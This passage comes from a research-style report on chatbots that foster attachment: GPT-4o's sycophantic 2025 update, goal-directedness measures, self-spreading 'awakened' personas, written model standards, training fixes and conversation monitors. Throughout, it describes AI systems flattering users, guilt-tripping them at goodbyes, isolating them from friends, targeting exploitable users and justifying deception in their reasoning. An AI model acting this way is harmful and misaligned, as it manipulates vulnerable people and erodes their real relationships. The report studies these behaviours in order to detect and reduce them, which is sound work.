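OpenAI soon had a similar problem in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged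 impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before the release, some expert testers said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the update did well in A/B testing, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who were given it with those of people using the old version. OpenAI followed the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

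*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that, according to four employees, users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to keep conversations going. After withdrawing it, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

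A/B testing can therefore reward attachment-seeking even when no training signal does. If a company makes several versions of a model and releases the one users return to most often, it selects for whatever made them return, including any clinginess. This selection is much weaker than training because it chooses among a handful of finished versions instead of adjusting the model thousands of times. It is unlikely to produce an elaborate strategy, but it could make a model steadily clingier over several updates.

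OpenAI says that it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable, because people do return to useful things, but they may also return because they are attached, and return visits alone don't show which is the case. The pressure to increase return visits has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

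The update is good evidence that user feedback can make a widely used model more sycophantic. The evidence that it made the model seek attachment is less direct, although the two traits are related. When Kirk and colleagues increased the strength of their relationship-seeking vector from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 to 89 per cent. This shows that making a model more relationship-seeking also makes it more sycophantic, but the reverse might not be true.

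### A measure of goal-directedness

A behaviour that training has rewarded may be no more than a habit, whereas a goal-directed system changes its means when they fail. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn a related idea into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a particular goal. For a single choice among n options it is:

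MEG = max over p of the average of [log p(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

The formula averages over the choices the system actually makes. Each p is a prediction of how a system with the goal would behave at a given level of competence if its behaviour were otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the level of competence that gives the best predictions, then subtracts the score for guessing at random. When a system makes several choices, the formula adds up the terms for each.

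In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives "toward the cheese" a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69.

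This test works only if the cheese's location varies, and a test for chatbots needs similar variation in which tactic keeps users talking. Suppose a chatbot can answer a goodbye with either flattery or guilt. Half of the simulated users stay only if flattered and the other half only if made to feel guilty, and their earlier messages show which kind they are. A chatbot that always uses guilt has an MEG of 0 for the goal of keeping users, because its choice doesn't depend on what would work. One that picks the effective tactic 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse.

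MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero on their measure for any outcome it cannot affect. This rules out some existing tests as evidence about goals. For example, Singh and colleagues told their simulated user to keep escalating even if the chatbot pushed back. If nothing the chatbot writes can make the user leave, the test cannot show whether the chatbot has the goal of making the user stay.

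MEG would also give a low score to a system that was trying hard but was bad at persuasion. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model uses them fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. To adapt this to attachment, a tester could first measure the model's ability by instructing it to keep users talking. Suppose the model keeps 60 per cent of users with that instruction and 30 per cent without it, while random replies keep 20 per cent. Without the instruction, the model would be using a quarter of its ability, (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25.

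### Refusals, reruns and written reasoning

Nobody appears to have run these measurements on a chatbot that seeks attachment, but existing evidence bears on three simpler tests.

Bing kept returning to love after Roose refused it, though mostly by contradicting him. Kirk and colleagues show that such persistence is weak evidence of a goal. Halfway through a conversation, simulated users asked the steered model to change its style, for example to act more like a tool. At steering strengths of ±1.5, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points out of 10, while models given only a prompt telling them how to behave shifted by about 4 points. The steered model persisted because the software kept adding the vector to its activations, so it had no need to plan around the request. It would still have looked very stubborn to a user who didn't know about the vector.

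A goal should also produce similar behaviour in reruns and in new contexts. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one scenario usually carried over to similar ones and often to quite different ones. A model that had learned only a list of replies would not do this, but a model that had learned a broad habit, such as telling people whatever they want to hear, could do it without aiming at any result. Evidence from companion chatbots is weaker because most of it comes from single conversations that nobody reran.

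The third test is to look for the goal in a model's written reasoning, the notes that some models produce before they reply. Williams and colleagues asked their trained models for such notes and found that these almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The notes often showed open willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, supposedly for the user's own benefit. They rarely gave a harmful motive without this excuse. Training had rewarded or punished only the replies, yet it distorted the notes too.

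A companion chatbot might therefore write "she needs someone who understands her" in its reasoning when an honest account would be "this will stop her leaving". If its reasoning never mentions keeping the user, that is weak evidence that it has no such goal. Reasoning that does mention it is stronger evidence that the chatbot has the goal, but not proof, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrived at its reply. The mention could also be part of a role the chatbot is playing, such as the private thoughts of a jealous character.

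### Personas that recruit their users

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez makes the most ambitious claim that chatbots pursue their own goals. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" an AI. Most had used GPT-4o. Lopez reports that the awakenings surged at the start of April 2025. After an awakening, by this account, the user and the AI persona began posting as a pair, and their relationship often became romantic. Later they took up a project together. Many of these projects spread texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or preserved the persona so that it could reappear elsewhere.

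The personas produced text on similar themes, including spirals, consciousness and the pain of being forgotten when a chat ends. Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez thinks the personas mostly spread without any intent, because those that happen to make people share them become common, but also considers the possibility that they deliberately use people to spread.

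The timing gives this account some support. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March set off the surge, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries independently describe a late-March version of GPT-4o as sycophantic. But the search method is biased, because it easily finds people who post about their AI on Reddit and misses anyone whose persona never suggested posting. A sample collected this way would seem to be full of personas that encourage posting even if most personas don't.

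One commenter objected that the essay leaves out what the users believe. People who think they have met a sentient being in distress will naturally try to help it, for instance by posting its messages. The commenter compared the essay to describing Christianity as a strange kind of text that infects people and makes them build churches, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't make the relationship harmless, and that users are also driven by inflated self-importance, which the AI encourages. Lopez has a fair point about harm, but the objection still weakens the case that the persona is an agent, because a sincere believer would spread its words whether or not the persona had a goal.

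Other readers pointed out that language models were writing about similar themes well before 2025, and that some of the imagery resembles internet horror fiction. If the themes were already in the models, the texts that users pass around may only trigger them and carry little information themselves. The personas would then resemble one another because they come from the same training data, as we would expect if the role-play account is right.

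*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, accepts the comparison with parasites but argues that the parasite is a pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could sincerely wish its user well while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming people. One of the essay's predictions is that by late 2026 there should be distinct strains, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public spread, with the second kind doing more harm. If the personas still look much alike by then, that would count against the theory.

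*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) provides experimental evidence that selection alone can produce something like these personas. The researchers bred messages that spread among AI agents, keeping the ones that spread best and having a language model write variations on them. Although the messages promoted causes as different as whale conservation and the dominance of one country, many developed the same voice, with a heavy focus on consciousness, persistence and "resonance". In some chains of agents, the original cause faded away while the message kept spreading just as well, which fits the view that the pattern can persist without its apparent purpose.

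The experiment involved agents, not people, and the variations may reflect what the model that wrote them had learned about how contagious messages sound. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread. The researchers also searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at such messages but no evidence that any had been very successful. Selection could have produced the personas Lopez describes, but nobody has shown that they spread widely without enthusiastic human help.

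### A habit, a character's goal or the model's goal

To say that a chatbot has a relational goal describes only what its replies tend to do. That tendency could come from a habit, from a goal that belongs to a character the model is playing, or from a goal that the model itself learned in training. These lead one to expect different behaviour:

| Test | Habit | Character's goal | Model's own goal |
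|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic fails | Repeats it, or stops | Tries others that suit the character | Tries others, including ones that don't suit the character |
| The usual tactic drives this user away | Uses it anyway | Changes it if the character would notice | Changes it |
| The model plays a different character | Continues if the same cues appear | Stops, unless the new character wants the same thing | Continues |
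| The model writes out its reasoning | Need not mention the user staying | Gives the character's motives | May mention it, or give a better-sounding reason |

An operator's goal can look like any of these to a user. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day, which 22 adults chatted with for a month. The researchers gave Day a goal and a strategy for each conversation, such as pressing for more detail about feelings or abruptly changing the subject, and did not tell the participants until the end. One participant concluded that "it has a mind of its own". Day's persistence came from its instructions, and some participants were disenchanted when they saw them. A user's impression that a chatbot wants something is therefore poor evidence about the source of its behaviour.

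The steered Llama model is the clearest case of a habit, because the researchers know exactly what caused its behaviour. Bing's declarations and the jealous Character.AI companion fit a character's goal better, since their tactics resembled what such characters do in fiction. The models that Williams and colleagues trained are the best candidates for a goal learned in training, because they treated users differently according to what each would reward. But a learned association would be enough to explain even this behaviour, since a model could encourage users who showed signs of dependence because doing so had earned approval, without representing approval as something to obtain.

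Researchers could distinguish a habit from a goal by testing a model where none of the replies rewarded in training makes users stay. They could reward one copy of a model when users return and another when its answers are correct, then have both talk to simulated users who stay only for something neither copy met in training, such as a joke or a game of chess. If the first copy discovered what made users stay and used it much more often than the second, and did so while playing several different characters, habit alone would not explain its behaviour.

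## Training models to be warm without seeking attachment

A developer can try to train clinginess out of a model without knowing whether it is a habit or a goal, but the developer needs to decide how the model should behave instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents on that question.

### What the written standards ask for

OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values behind it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value bears most directly on attachment, because a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty for logging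 off weakens that ability.

OpenAI had dealt with relationships more explicitly a year earlier, when it revised the Spec in October 2025 to say that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". In March 2026, OpenAI described a section that commits the company to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is important because the company regards return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

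Joanne Jang of OpenAI argues in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that a chatbot's default character should have no backstory, romantic interests, fear of death or drive to preserve itself, but shouldn't come across as cold.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a document from Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept any reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. Someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should get it, but Claude should also show that it cares about the person "having other beneficial sources of support". Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The constitution describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

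Anthropic is less wary than Jang of giving a model a human-like character. Its constitution describes Claude in terms normally reserved for people, such as "virtue", and suggests that some human-like qualities "may be actively desirable".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's document, which sets rules of action, and Anthropic's, which describes a character. OpenAI's October revision removed passages on kindness and on loving humanity. OpenAI calls this retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz thinks it was a mistake. The experiments on Claude's "loving" vector give some support to each side, since strengthening it increased sycophancy and weakening it made the model harsher.

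Parts of the Spec are only defaults. Mowshowitz explains that a user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and that even a hint can override a guideline. The new version also lets style follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Such defaults mostly govern what a model does unasked, so they would count against Bing's declaration to Roose but have less force once a user has asked for a girlfriend.

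Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that models will meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests to measure how closely its models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

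### Teaching a model to set boundaries kindly

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has Claude use the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own replies during training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the constitution to generate training data and rank replies.

Suppose a user writes that nobody else listens, and the model drafts a reply saying it understands the user better than their friends do. The training software then has the model check the draft against the passage on isolation. The model should flag the comparison with friends and write a second reply that is just as sympathetic but leaves the comparison out. Training on the second reply makes the model more likely to answer that way.

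This can weaken a habit whether the model learned it from romantic fiction or from users' ratings. It helps less when an operator instructs the model to act jealous, unless the training also covers refusing such instructions. Its weakness is that the model won't revise a remark that isolates the user if it doesn't notice the problem. One small model in *Lost in Delusion* missed most delusional messages even when told to look for them.

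More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI with the October 2025 update to GPT-5, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. The company also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train and evaluate the model.

OpenAI published one of the resulting replies, to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user and says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It also offers to be there "anytime", and ends by asking what makes talking to it easier than talking to people.

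The INTIMA benchmark would mark that offer and that question as reinforcing companionship. The question could help someone work out why they find people difficult, but it could also keep them chatting for another twenty minutes. The effect depends on the user, so a label on a single reply can't show whether the reply was good.

OpenAI measured the update in three ways:

| Where OpenAI looked | Compared with | Who judged | Fall in undesired replies |
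|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | OpenAI's estimate | About 80% |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Automated grader | From 50% of replies to 3%, a fall of 94% |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance | GPT-4o | Clinicians | 42% |

All three show an improvement, but it was much smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated grader's. This may be partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the August version of GPT-5. Another likely reason is that the grader follows the same guides that OpenAI used in training, and a model can learn to satisfy those guides more fully than it satisfies a psychologist. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so the grader's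 97 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the share of replies that most experts would approve of.

Later models have kept at least some of the gain. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o when Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed real conversations. OpenAI changed many things between those two models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from training on emotional reliance.

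### Long conversations and a stable character

A model that replies kindly to a single message may not do so after 300 messages. In the calculation about the lovelorn character, weakening the evidence in each turn delayed the character's takeover more than lowering its starting probability did. Training on opening messages mostly lowers the starting probability. To weaken the evidence, a developer would have to train on the later turns of long emotional conversations, so that the model learns to keep answering as the Assistant when the transcript already contains a lot of romance. Such training addresses both persona drift and role-play capture.

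OpenAI has tested its models on difficult long conversations, which it based on real situations and chose because models were likely to fail in them. It estimates that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in conversations about self-harm and suicide, where a wrong answer is fairly easy to define. Attachment is harder to test because each reply may be only slightly warmer than the last. In the replay study, a longer history still raised GPT-5.4's relational rate somewhat.

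Long conversations are also expensive to produce, since someone has to write or simulate hundreds of turns before the one that matters. Real logs come from people in distress, so training on them also raises privacy concerns.

A developer can also try to give the model a clearer character. If drift happens because post-training leaves the Assistant persona underspecified, a fuller description should make the model less likely to slip into a lovelorn one. Character training aims to keep the model close to the Assistant persona without outside intervention such as activation capping. Anthropic trains Claude partly on data based on the company's thinking about Claude's ideal character, and in-house experts advise on how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations.

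Askell and colleagues argue that this works better than adding more rules, because even narrow training can change a model's general idea of who it is. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up. A model trained to follow it even when that doesn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting the user's needs. They offer no experiment on this rule, but the effect they describe resembles the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. If they are right, training a model to end every sad conversation with "call a friend" could also make it indifferent to the user.

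A model that relies on judgement is less predictable than one that follows rules, and harder to evaluate. An outsider can count how often a model recommends professional help, but would struggle to measure whether it cares about a user as a good friend would.

The comparisons between companies don't settle which approach is better. Anthropic's models did best in the tests by Singh and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 in the replayed conversations.

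### Rewarding later well-being

Both methods leave a conflict in place if the company keeps rewarding replies that users approve of at the time. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* describes a 2026 experiment, published in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others at Stanford, that shows how this conflict affects a user's other relationships. People trusted sycophantic replies about a dispute more and were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. They also became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise or make amends. A chatbot can therefore damage a friendship without acting jealous, and training on either ratings or return visits would reward it for doing so.

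In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the current Model Spec criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It says the model should consider how the user might respond on reflection, for instance by regretting an angry email.

Training could reward this more directly. A developer could take a system like Chai's, in which a second model scores draft replies, and retrain that model to predict what the user says a week later, for example about whether they made up with their sister or are glad they spent the evening chatting.

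Sad people tend to report lower well-being whatever the chatbot writes, so a second model trained on raw reports would learn that replies typical of sad conversations predict bad outcomes. The chatbot might then learn to avoid talking about grief. To correct for this, the developer would have to randomise some replies and compare people who started in a similar state.

The effect may also be too small to learn from. The month-long steering trial by Kirk and colleagues found no average effect on emotional health, and any effect it missed was probably no larger than 0.05 standard deviations. A trial would need about 6,300 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. ChatGPT has far more users than that, so OpenAI could use well-being to choose between finished models, as it now uses A/B tests. But such a trial couldn't show which of a thousand replies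 helped or harmed a user.

A model could also learn to influence the reports themselves, much as a model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out the few users who would reward harmful replies. A user who depends on a chatbot may sincerely report that life has never been better, so it would help to include questions whose answers are harder to inflate, such as how often the user saw friends that week.

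### Rewriting companion characters

When an operator's instructions make a character jealous, rewriting them removes the cause directly. Ani's instructions could have described a woman who has friends of her own, likes hearing about the user's friends, and says goodnight without protesting. This would also reduce the risk of role-play capture, because the transcript would no longer open with a needy lover for the model to keep playing.

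The operator would lose less business than it might fear. In experiments by De Freitas's team, a companion's claim to need the user made people much keener to quit the app, so removing such claims may even help the business. The "One more thing" hook had no such drawback, so an operator guided by revenue would keep using it even after removing the claims of need.

Reminding users that the companion is an AI would be easier than rewriting the companion, but it is unlikely to be enough. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers, and finds that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so these reactions may be less common among other users. Even so, someone who feels guilty about abandoning a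 companion already knows it is software, and a reminder doesn't address what the companion said it needed.

Character design can also make leaving easier. Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. They quote a Replika user who could not stop worrying about what would happen to the companion if the two could no longer talk. They contrast two endings for Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset children, but some that grew up found a partner and moved away. A companion app could let a user who wants to leave choose an ending like the second, in which the character is content and has somewhere to go. The user should start it, because a scripted departure could hurt someone who wasn't ready.

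Instructions can have less effect as a conversation gets longer, though, so the operator may need to repeat them near the end of the transcript. On platforms where users write the characters, the operator would also have to add its own text to every character card, even when fans want the character to be a possessive boyfriend.

If an operator wants a manipulative companion, only the model's developer can stop it through training. Anthropic's constitution lets operators give Claude a persona, and tells Claude to follow unusual instructions when a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. An operator has an obvious business reason to have Claude play a flirtatious girlfriend. In a way, it also has a business reason to have Claude make users feel guilty for seeing their friends, but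 Claude would have to refuse that because of the harm. The operator could then switch to another company's model or to one it can download and retrain.

### Coldness, adult choice and denied feelings

People who rely on a warm chatbot may suffer when a developer makes it less warm. Fortune (2026) reported objections from GPT-4o's remaining users shortly before OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. About 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, or roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used it every day. One wrote that every model can say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Users also complained that they did not connect with GPT-5.2 in the same way, partly because its guardrails discouraged the relationships they had formed.

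If that user is right, they valued something other than declarations of love, and a model could in principle provide it without declaring love. But this also means that banning such declarations won't prevent attachment.

In the steering trial, people assigned to cold versions for a month were no worse off emotionally on average, which gives some reassurance about coolness. But those people had not lost anything, so the trial provides little evidence about someone whose companion of two years turns formal overnight. A developer could reduce the harm by giving notice, changing the model gradually, and making sure the new model responds to grief with interest before it mentions anyone else the person might talk to. Askell and colleagues would accept much of this objection, since they regard excessive caution as a real drawback and say that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'".

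Adults may also want romance from a chatbot, and how they spend their time is their choice. Both companies' documents give this argument some weight. The constitution recognises a user's right to make decisions about their own life. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model not to treat its guess about what a user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

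Knox and colleagues answer that giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now, but who also wants to quit, serves the first wish and works against the second. The comparison works for users who have said they want to cut down. It is weaker for users who have thought about their chatbot use and are content with it, because then only the developer thinks there is a problem.

A user who chooses a romance hasn't agreed to everything a fictional lover might do. The woman whose Character.AI companion made ordinary scenes sexual had chosen the companion, but she had also told it to stop, and respecting her choice meant obeying her. An operator could let adults pick a jealous character through a setting outside the conversation, as long as a plain request to stop always ends the scene and the jealousy never extends to advice about real people. The last condition would be the hardest to enforce,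 because a user with a jealous AI boyfriend will eventually mention a real partner to it.

The objection about feelings is that training scores what a model writes, so a model trained to deny having feelings might stop mentioning them while whatever produced its clingy replies stays the same. A model's text doesn't always reveal what is driving its behavior. Strengthening the representation of "desperate" in Claude sometimes made it cheat with no sign of desperation in the text. Suppressing one kind of reply can also encourage another. The booking model that Williams and colleagues trained mostly stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips. A companion trained never to say "I'll miss you" might likewise learn to bring up another topic whenever the user says goodbye.

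One reply is that removing emotional language helps even if nothing else changes, because the words themselves cause much of the harm. This is true of a threat of self-harm, but less true of a calmly worded remark that encourages the user to withdraw from other people, because it contains no emotional language to remove.

A developer can train a model not to use feelings as leverage without training it to deny having any. Similarly, a therapist who is fond of a client can avoid using that fondness to keep the client from leaving without lying about it. Telling a user "I need you" puts pressure on them whether or not it is true, so a standard can forbid it regardless of whether the model feels anything.

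Researchers can also check whether training changed more than a chatbot's wording. In the one message about isolation that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, post-training lowered the activity of Claude's internal representation of "jealous". A developer training a companion not to plead when users say goodbye could measure such representations at thousands of goodbyes, before and after training, and count every delaying tactic along with the pleas. If the pleas disappeared but "desperate" stayed as active as before and offers of "one more thing" became more common, the training would have changed little beyond the companion's wording.

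## Detecting and interrupting the behaviour in use

Training reduces relationship-seeking behaviour but does not eliminate it, and many operators deploy models that another company trained. Operators can also monitor conversations and step in when a chatbot starts pleading with a user or disparaging the user's family. They are better placed to do this than outside researchers because they have the full transcript, the chatbot's standing instructions and any stored memories.

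### What to flag

A basic monitor is a second language model that labels each of the chatbot's messages, much as researchers labelled the chat logs. Four labels would cover most of the behaviour: declaring love, claiming to need the user, criticising the user's partner, family or friends, and resisting a goodbye. The monitor needs to see the earlier messages too, because "Don't go" is resistance if the user has just said goodnight, but not if it is a line in a farewell scene the user asked for.

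A single message can seem more or less harmful than it is. The Replika companion that wrote "you have me" had just reassured its user that she would meet many people, and criticism of a partner may be good advice if the partner is violent. The reply that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine about his brother contains no endearment or open insult, so a monitor could easily miss it. The Carnegie Mellon team that Lindahl describes is trying to work out when to intervene, which is difficult because unhealthy attachments can develop through exchanges that each seem harmless.

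The monitor therefore has to score whole conversations, but it can't just count flags, because long conversations accumulate false ones. An alarm set off by the first flag would mostly pick out long conversations. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary chatbot message in 1,000. The chance of at least one false flag is then 1 per cent in a conversation with ten replies, but 92 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰) in one with 2,500 replies, roughly as many as in the longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs.

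A monitor can measure a behaviour by dividing the number of times the chatbot did it by the number of times it had the opportunity. A chatbot that resisted seven of ten goodbyes scores 0.7, while one that resisted two of 300 scores less than 0.01. The monitor can likewise count each mention of a boyfriend or a sister as an opportunity to interfere in that relationship. It should give more weight to behaviour that the user did not prompt, and more still to behaviour that continues after a refusal. It also has to carry the tally over from one chat to the next, or it would miss a chatbot that disparages the user's sister once a night for a month.

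### How many alarms would be wrong

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an operator checks a million conversations, and in 1,000 of them the chatbot repeatedly pushes the user toward itself or away from other people. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (its false-alarm rate), it raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so 92 per cent of its flags are wrong.

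These figures are invented because no company has published the true base rate. The closest published figure is OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, the share of weekly users who show signs of attachment. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with sensitivity kept at 90 per cent.

| Product | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are wrong |
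|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| General-purpose assistant | 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| Companion app | 10% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| Companion app | 10% | 30% | 90,000 | 270,000 | 75% |

The last row is more realistic for a companion app than the one above it, because many of the app's users have chosen a romantic chatbot. These chatbots declare love and complain about goodbyes because the users want them to, and the words can be identical to those in a harmful conversation. Running a second monitor on the flagged conversations would remove many random errors, but it would probably wrongly flag the same love scenes as the first.

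To reduce these errors, the monitor could concentrate on behaviour that users do not consent to just by agreeing to a romance, such as continuing after a plain request to stop, giving advice about a real partner, or denying that a story is fiction when the user sincerely asks. These cases are still hard to identify, because "My husband will be home soon" could refer to the user's husband or a character's, and "stop" could be part of the scene. The operator could give users a button outside the conversation that always ends the fiction, so that stopping it does not depend on how the monitor interprets their words.

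The harm done by a wrong flag depends on how the company responds to it. If the software only adds a line to the model's instructions, most users would never notice. If an employee reads the conversation, 92 of every 100 flagged users have a private chat exposed by mistake. Reviewing the 10,890 flags in the first example would also take about 1,800 hours, at ten minutes each.

### Matching the response to the cause

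An operator can respond to a flag in several ways, which address different causes:

| Response | What it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that this is an AI | A user's false belief; none of the causes in the model | The reminder becomes part of the story |
| Fresh context | Persona drift and role-play capture | Memory, a character description or the user brings the persona back |
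| Switch of model | Tendencies that one model learned in training, including a readiness to stay in a role | The new model continues the old transcript, or the user grieves for the old one |
| Break | The user's exposure, whatever the cause | The same transcript is waiting when the user returns |
| Limits on memory | Role-play capture that carries over between chats | The chatbot also forgets useful facts, such as a recent crisis |
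| Human review | Any cause, including the operator's own instructions | Reviewers are too slow or too few, or nobody acts on what they find |

To decide whether to rewrite the character's instructions or start a fresh context, the operator could privately rerun the flagged exchange many times, changing one thing at a time. If removing the instructions stops the chatbot's pleading, the operator should rewrite them. If only removing the earlier conversation stops it, a fresh context is more likely to help.

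A reminder can fail because it fits the story, as Gemini's apparently did with Gavalas. If the chatbot delivers the reminder in its own voice, it can explain it away in the next line, for instance by saying that the company forces it to say so. A notice that the app displays outside the conversation is harder to explain away, because the app doesn't have to pass it to the model. The notice should also state that the story is invented, not only that the speaker is a machine.

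Starting a new context removes the earlier romantic messages that make further ones likely. This worked poorly for one person in Moore and colleagues' logs, who pasted a message preserving the persona into each new chat. An operator could carry over a plain summary of useful facts and leave out the chatbot's endearments, but a summary that records "the user and the assistant are married" would restart the romantic role.

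Users may experience any of these changes as a loss. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reviews research in which forgotten details, model changes and outages felt to users like disruptions to a relationship, and it recommends giving users control over what a companion remembers. That control conflicts with using memory limits to weaken a bond, because a deeply attached user will probably keep everything. The operator could let users delete any memory but refuse to store certain things, such as a claim that the chatbot would suffer if the user left.

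### What companies have tried

In February 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI relied partly on the public to find problems. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, reports that both companies said they released the technology partly to get the kind of feedback Roose provided. On 17 February, three days after Roose's conversation with Bing, Microsoft limited the chatbot to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft explained on its Bing blog that very long chats could confuse the model.

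Microsoft began loosening the limits within a week, to six exchanges per conversation and 60 per day, and by June it allowed 30 per conversation. The original limit would almost certainly have prevented Bing's declaration to Roose, which came after more than an hour. It would have done little to prevent manipulation by companion apps, where De Freitas's team got manipulative replies to goodbyes after only four exchanges. Microsoft did not publish how often Bing declared love at each limit. Those figures would have helped show whether conversation length was the cause, though the company was also changing the model and its instructions at the time.

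In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. The next month it began routing some sensitive messages, including some sent to GPT-4o, to models it considered safer. The switch applied to individual messages, so a user could get one reply from a different model and then return to the original. Some GPT-4o users objected that OpenAI was replacing their chosen model without asking them.

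No published trial appears to have measured how routing or reminders affected relationship-seeking behaviour. OpenAI reported an improvement on emotional reliance, but it came from an update to the model. The best evidence on routing is the replay study by Moore, Mock and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on the same transcripts but Grok 4.20 did worse, so the benefit depends on which model takes over. Because the original log resumed after each new reply, the study can't show whether one sober reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

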